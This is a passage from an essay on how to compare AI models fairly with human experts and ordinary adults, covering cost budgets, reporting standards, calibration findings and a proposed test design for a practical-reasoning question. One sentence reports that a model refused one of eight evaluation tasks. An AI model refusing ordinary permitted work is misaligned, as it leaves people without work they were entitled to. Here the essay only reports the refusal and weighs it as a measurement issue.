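The budgets were equal in computing but not in money. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly because of salaries. Jaffe and Sherburn think agents might do much better if they could spend as much as the experts cost. The computing limit also didn't count the models' thinking, so it didn't restrict how much they wrote between experiments. This setup is reasonable for testing who makes better use of scarce computing time. But a laboratory choosing between experts and agents would care about the total cost, and it would let the experts use AI.

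Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data. When they left that task out for everyone, the figure was 2.25, barely different from before. Refusing a task isn't evidence that a model lacks the ability to do it, just as it wasn't for Luria's peasants. But a customer who needs the job done would count the refusal as a failure.

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran an experiment on four of the tasks in which they concealed how they would score the work, as often happens in real research. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts never took this harder version, so the result also doesn't show that they would have done better on it.

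### What to report

Readers can judge such choices only if researchers describe them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) observe in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that researchers comparing people with machines may not even report how many people took part or how expert they were.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard that covers these details and more. It was designed for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but most of it applies to any comparison. Researchers who follow it report who the human participants were, how they were recruited and motivated, and how their test differed from the model's. If there was no human baseline, the researchers explain why and offer another comparison. They also state what results would have disproved their conclusions, and whether they committed to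 this beforehand. The standard covers only how well a test is reported, so a bad test can still meet it.

A report should also include more than average scores. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time and the experts about 20 per cent, so their averages were similar. But the experts could tell which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20 per cent however predictable they judged the result to be. A laboratory that wanted to skip unnecessary experiments could have used the experts' confident predictions, but not the models'.

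### The car wash question again

The car wash argument is worth testing properly, because the poll and the model tests used different conditions and nobody found out why people chose to walk. If a sceptic claims that a leading chatbot misses practical requirements that ordinary adults notice, and a defender replies that ordinary adults miss them just as often, the test should use ordinary adults, not experts or trained raters.

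A sample of about 1,200 people would be enough, if they were recruited to match one country's adult population in age and education and were all fluent in the language of the test. Half would answer quickly and half carefully. With 600 people in each half, the margin of error on a figure like the poll's 71.5 per cent is about 4 points. With 100 in each half, it would be about 9 points.

Models may have seen the original question in training, so the researchers should write 40 new pairs of questions and keep them private until the test is over. In one pair, for example, someone could ask whether to walk or drive to a garage 80 metres away. In the first version they need new windscreen wipers fitted, and in the second they only need to pay the bill for wipers fitted last week. Most pairs shouldn't involve cars. A separate panel should check the answers beforehand, and the researchers should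 report how many questions they dropped because the panel found them ambiguous.

Each person would answer 20 questions, half of which have a hidden requirement, and would never see both versions of a pair. The score would be:

score = share choosing the demanding option when it is necessary − share choosing it when it isn't

Someone who always gets it right scores 1, someone who always drives scores 0, and someone who guesses scores 0 on average. In the earlier study that used pairs like these, the human raters would have scored 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.61.

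| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Two practice questions with answers, then the test | The same text and practice questions |
| Quick version | Ten seconds per question | An immediate answer, with no reasoning first |
| Careful version | At least 30 seconds per question, with pen and paper | Reasoning in writing before the answer |
| Tools | No internet, AI or other people | No internet or code |
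| Attempts | One answer per question, then a second set of questions two weeks later | One answer per question, in 20 separate runs |
| Reward | A fixed fee, plus a bonus for each right answer | None |

Ten seconds of human thought isn't equivalent to an immediate answer from a model, so it is more informative to compare how much people's and models' answers each improve with more care. A second set of questions would show whether the same people keep making mistakes or everyone makes them occasionally.

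People working online might ask a chatbot for the answers, and the test would then compare models with models. To check for this, 200 of the participants should take the test in a supervised room without their phones. For the others, the web page should block copying and record when they switch to another window. At the end, the researchers should ask them whether they used AI, and promise to pay them either way. The researchers should decide in advance which signs of AI use will exclude someone, and shouldn't exclude anyone for their answers. If the online group still scores clearly higher than a similar supervised group, only the supervised results should count.

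After the main test, the researchers should give every person and model another try at the questions they got wrong, with a hint such as "What does the person need to have with them?" They should also give them reworded versions in which the distance is 5 kilometres instead of 80 metres.

A report of the comparison should show each person's score, because an average could hide a group of people who always fail. The same chart should show the model's average as a single test-taker, because 20 runs of one model aren't equivalent to 20 people. Reporting only the model's best run would be as misleading as reporting only the best person's score.

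Before the test, the two sides should agree on what results would count against them. The sceptic's claim fails if the model scores at least as high as the median person in the careful version. The defender's reply fails if nine out of ten people beat the model there. If the model scores between those two points, neither fails, because most ordinary adults do better than the model but some do as badly.

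Similar scores wouldn't be enough for the defender if the people's and the model's errors had different causes. If a hint or more time corrects most of the people's mistakes but few of the model's, the people had the ability and the model probably didn't. The causes also differ if only the model changes its answer when the garage is further away.
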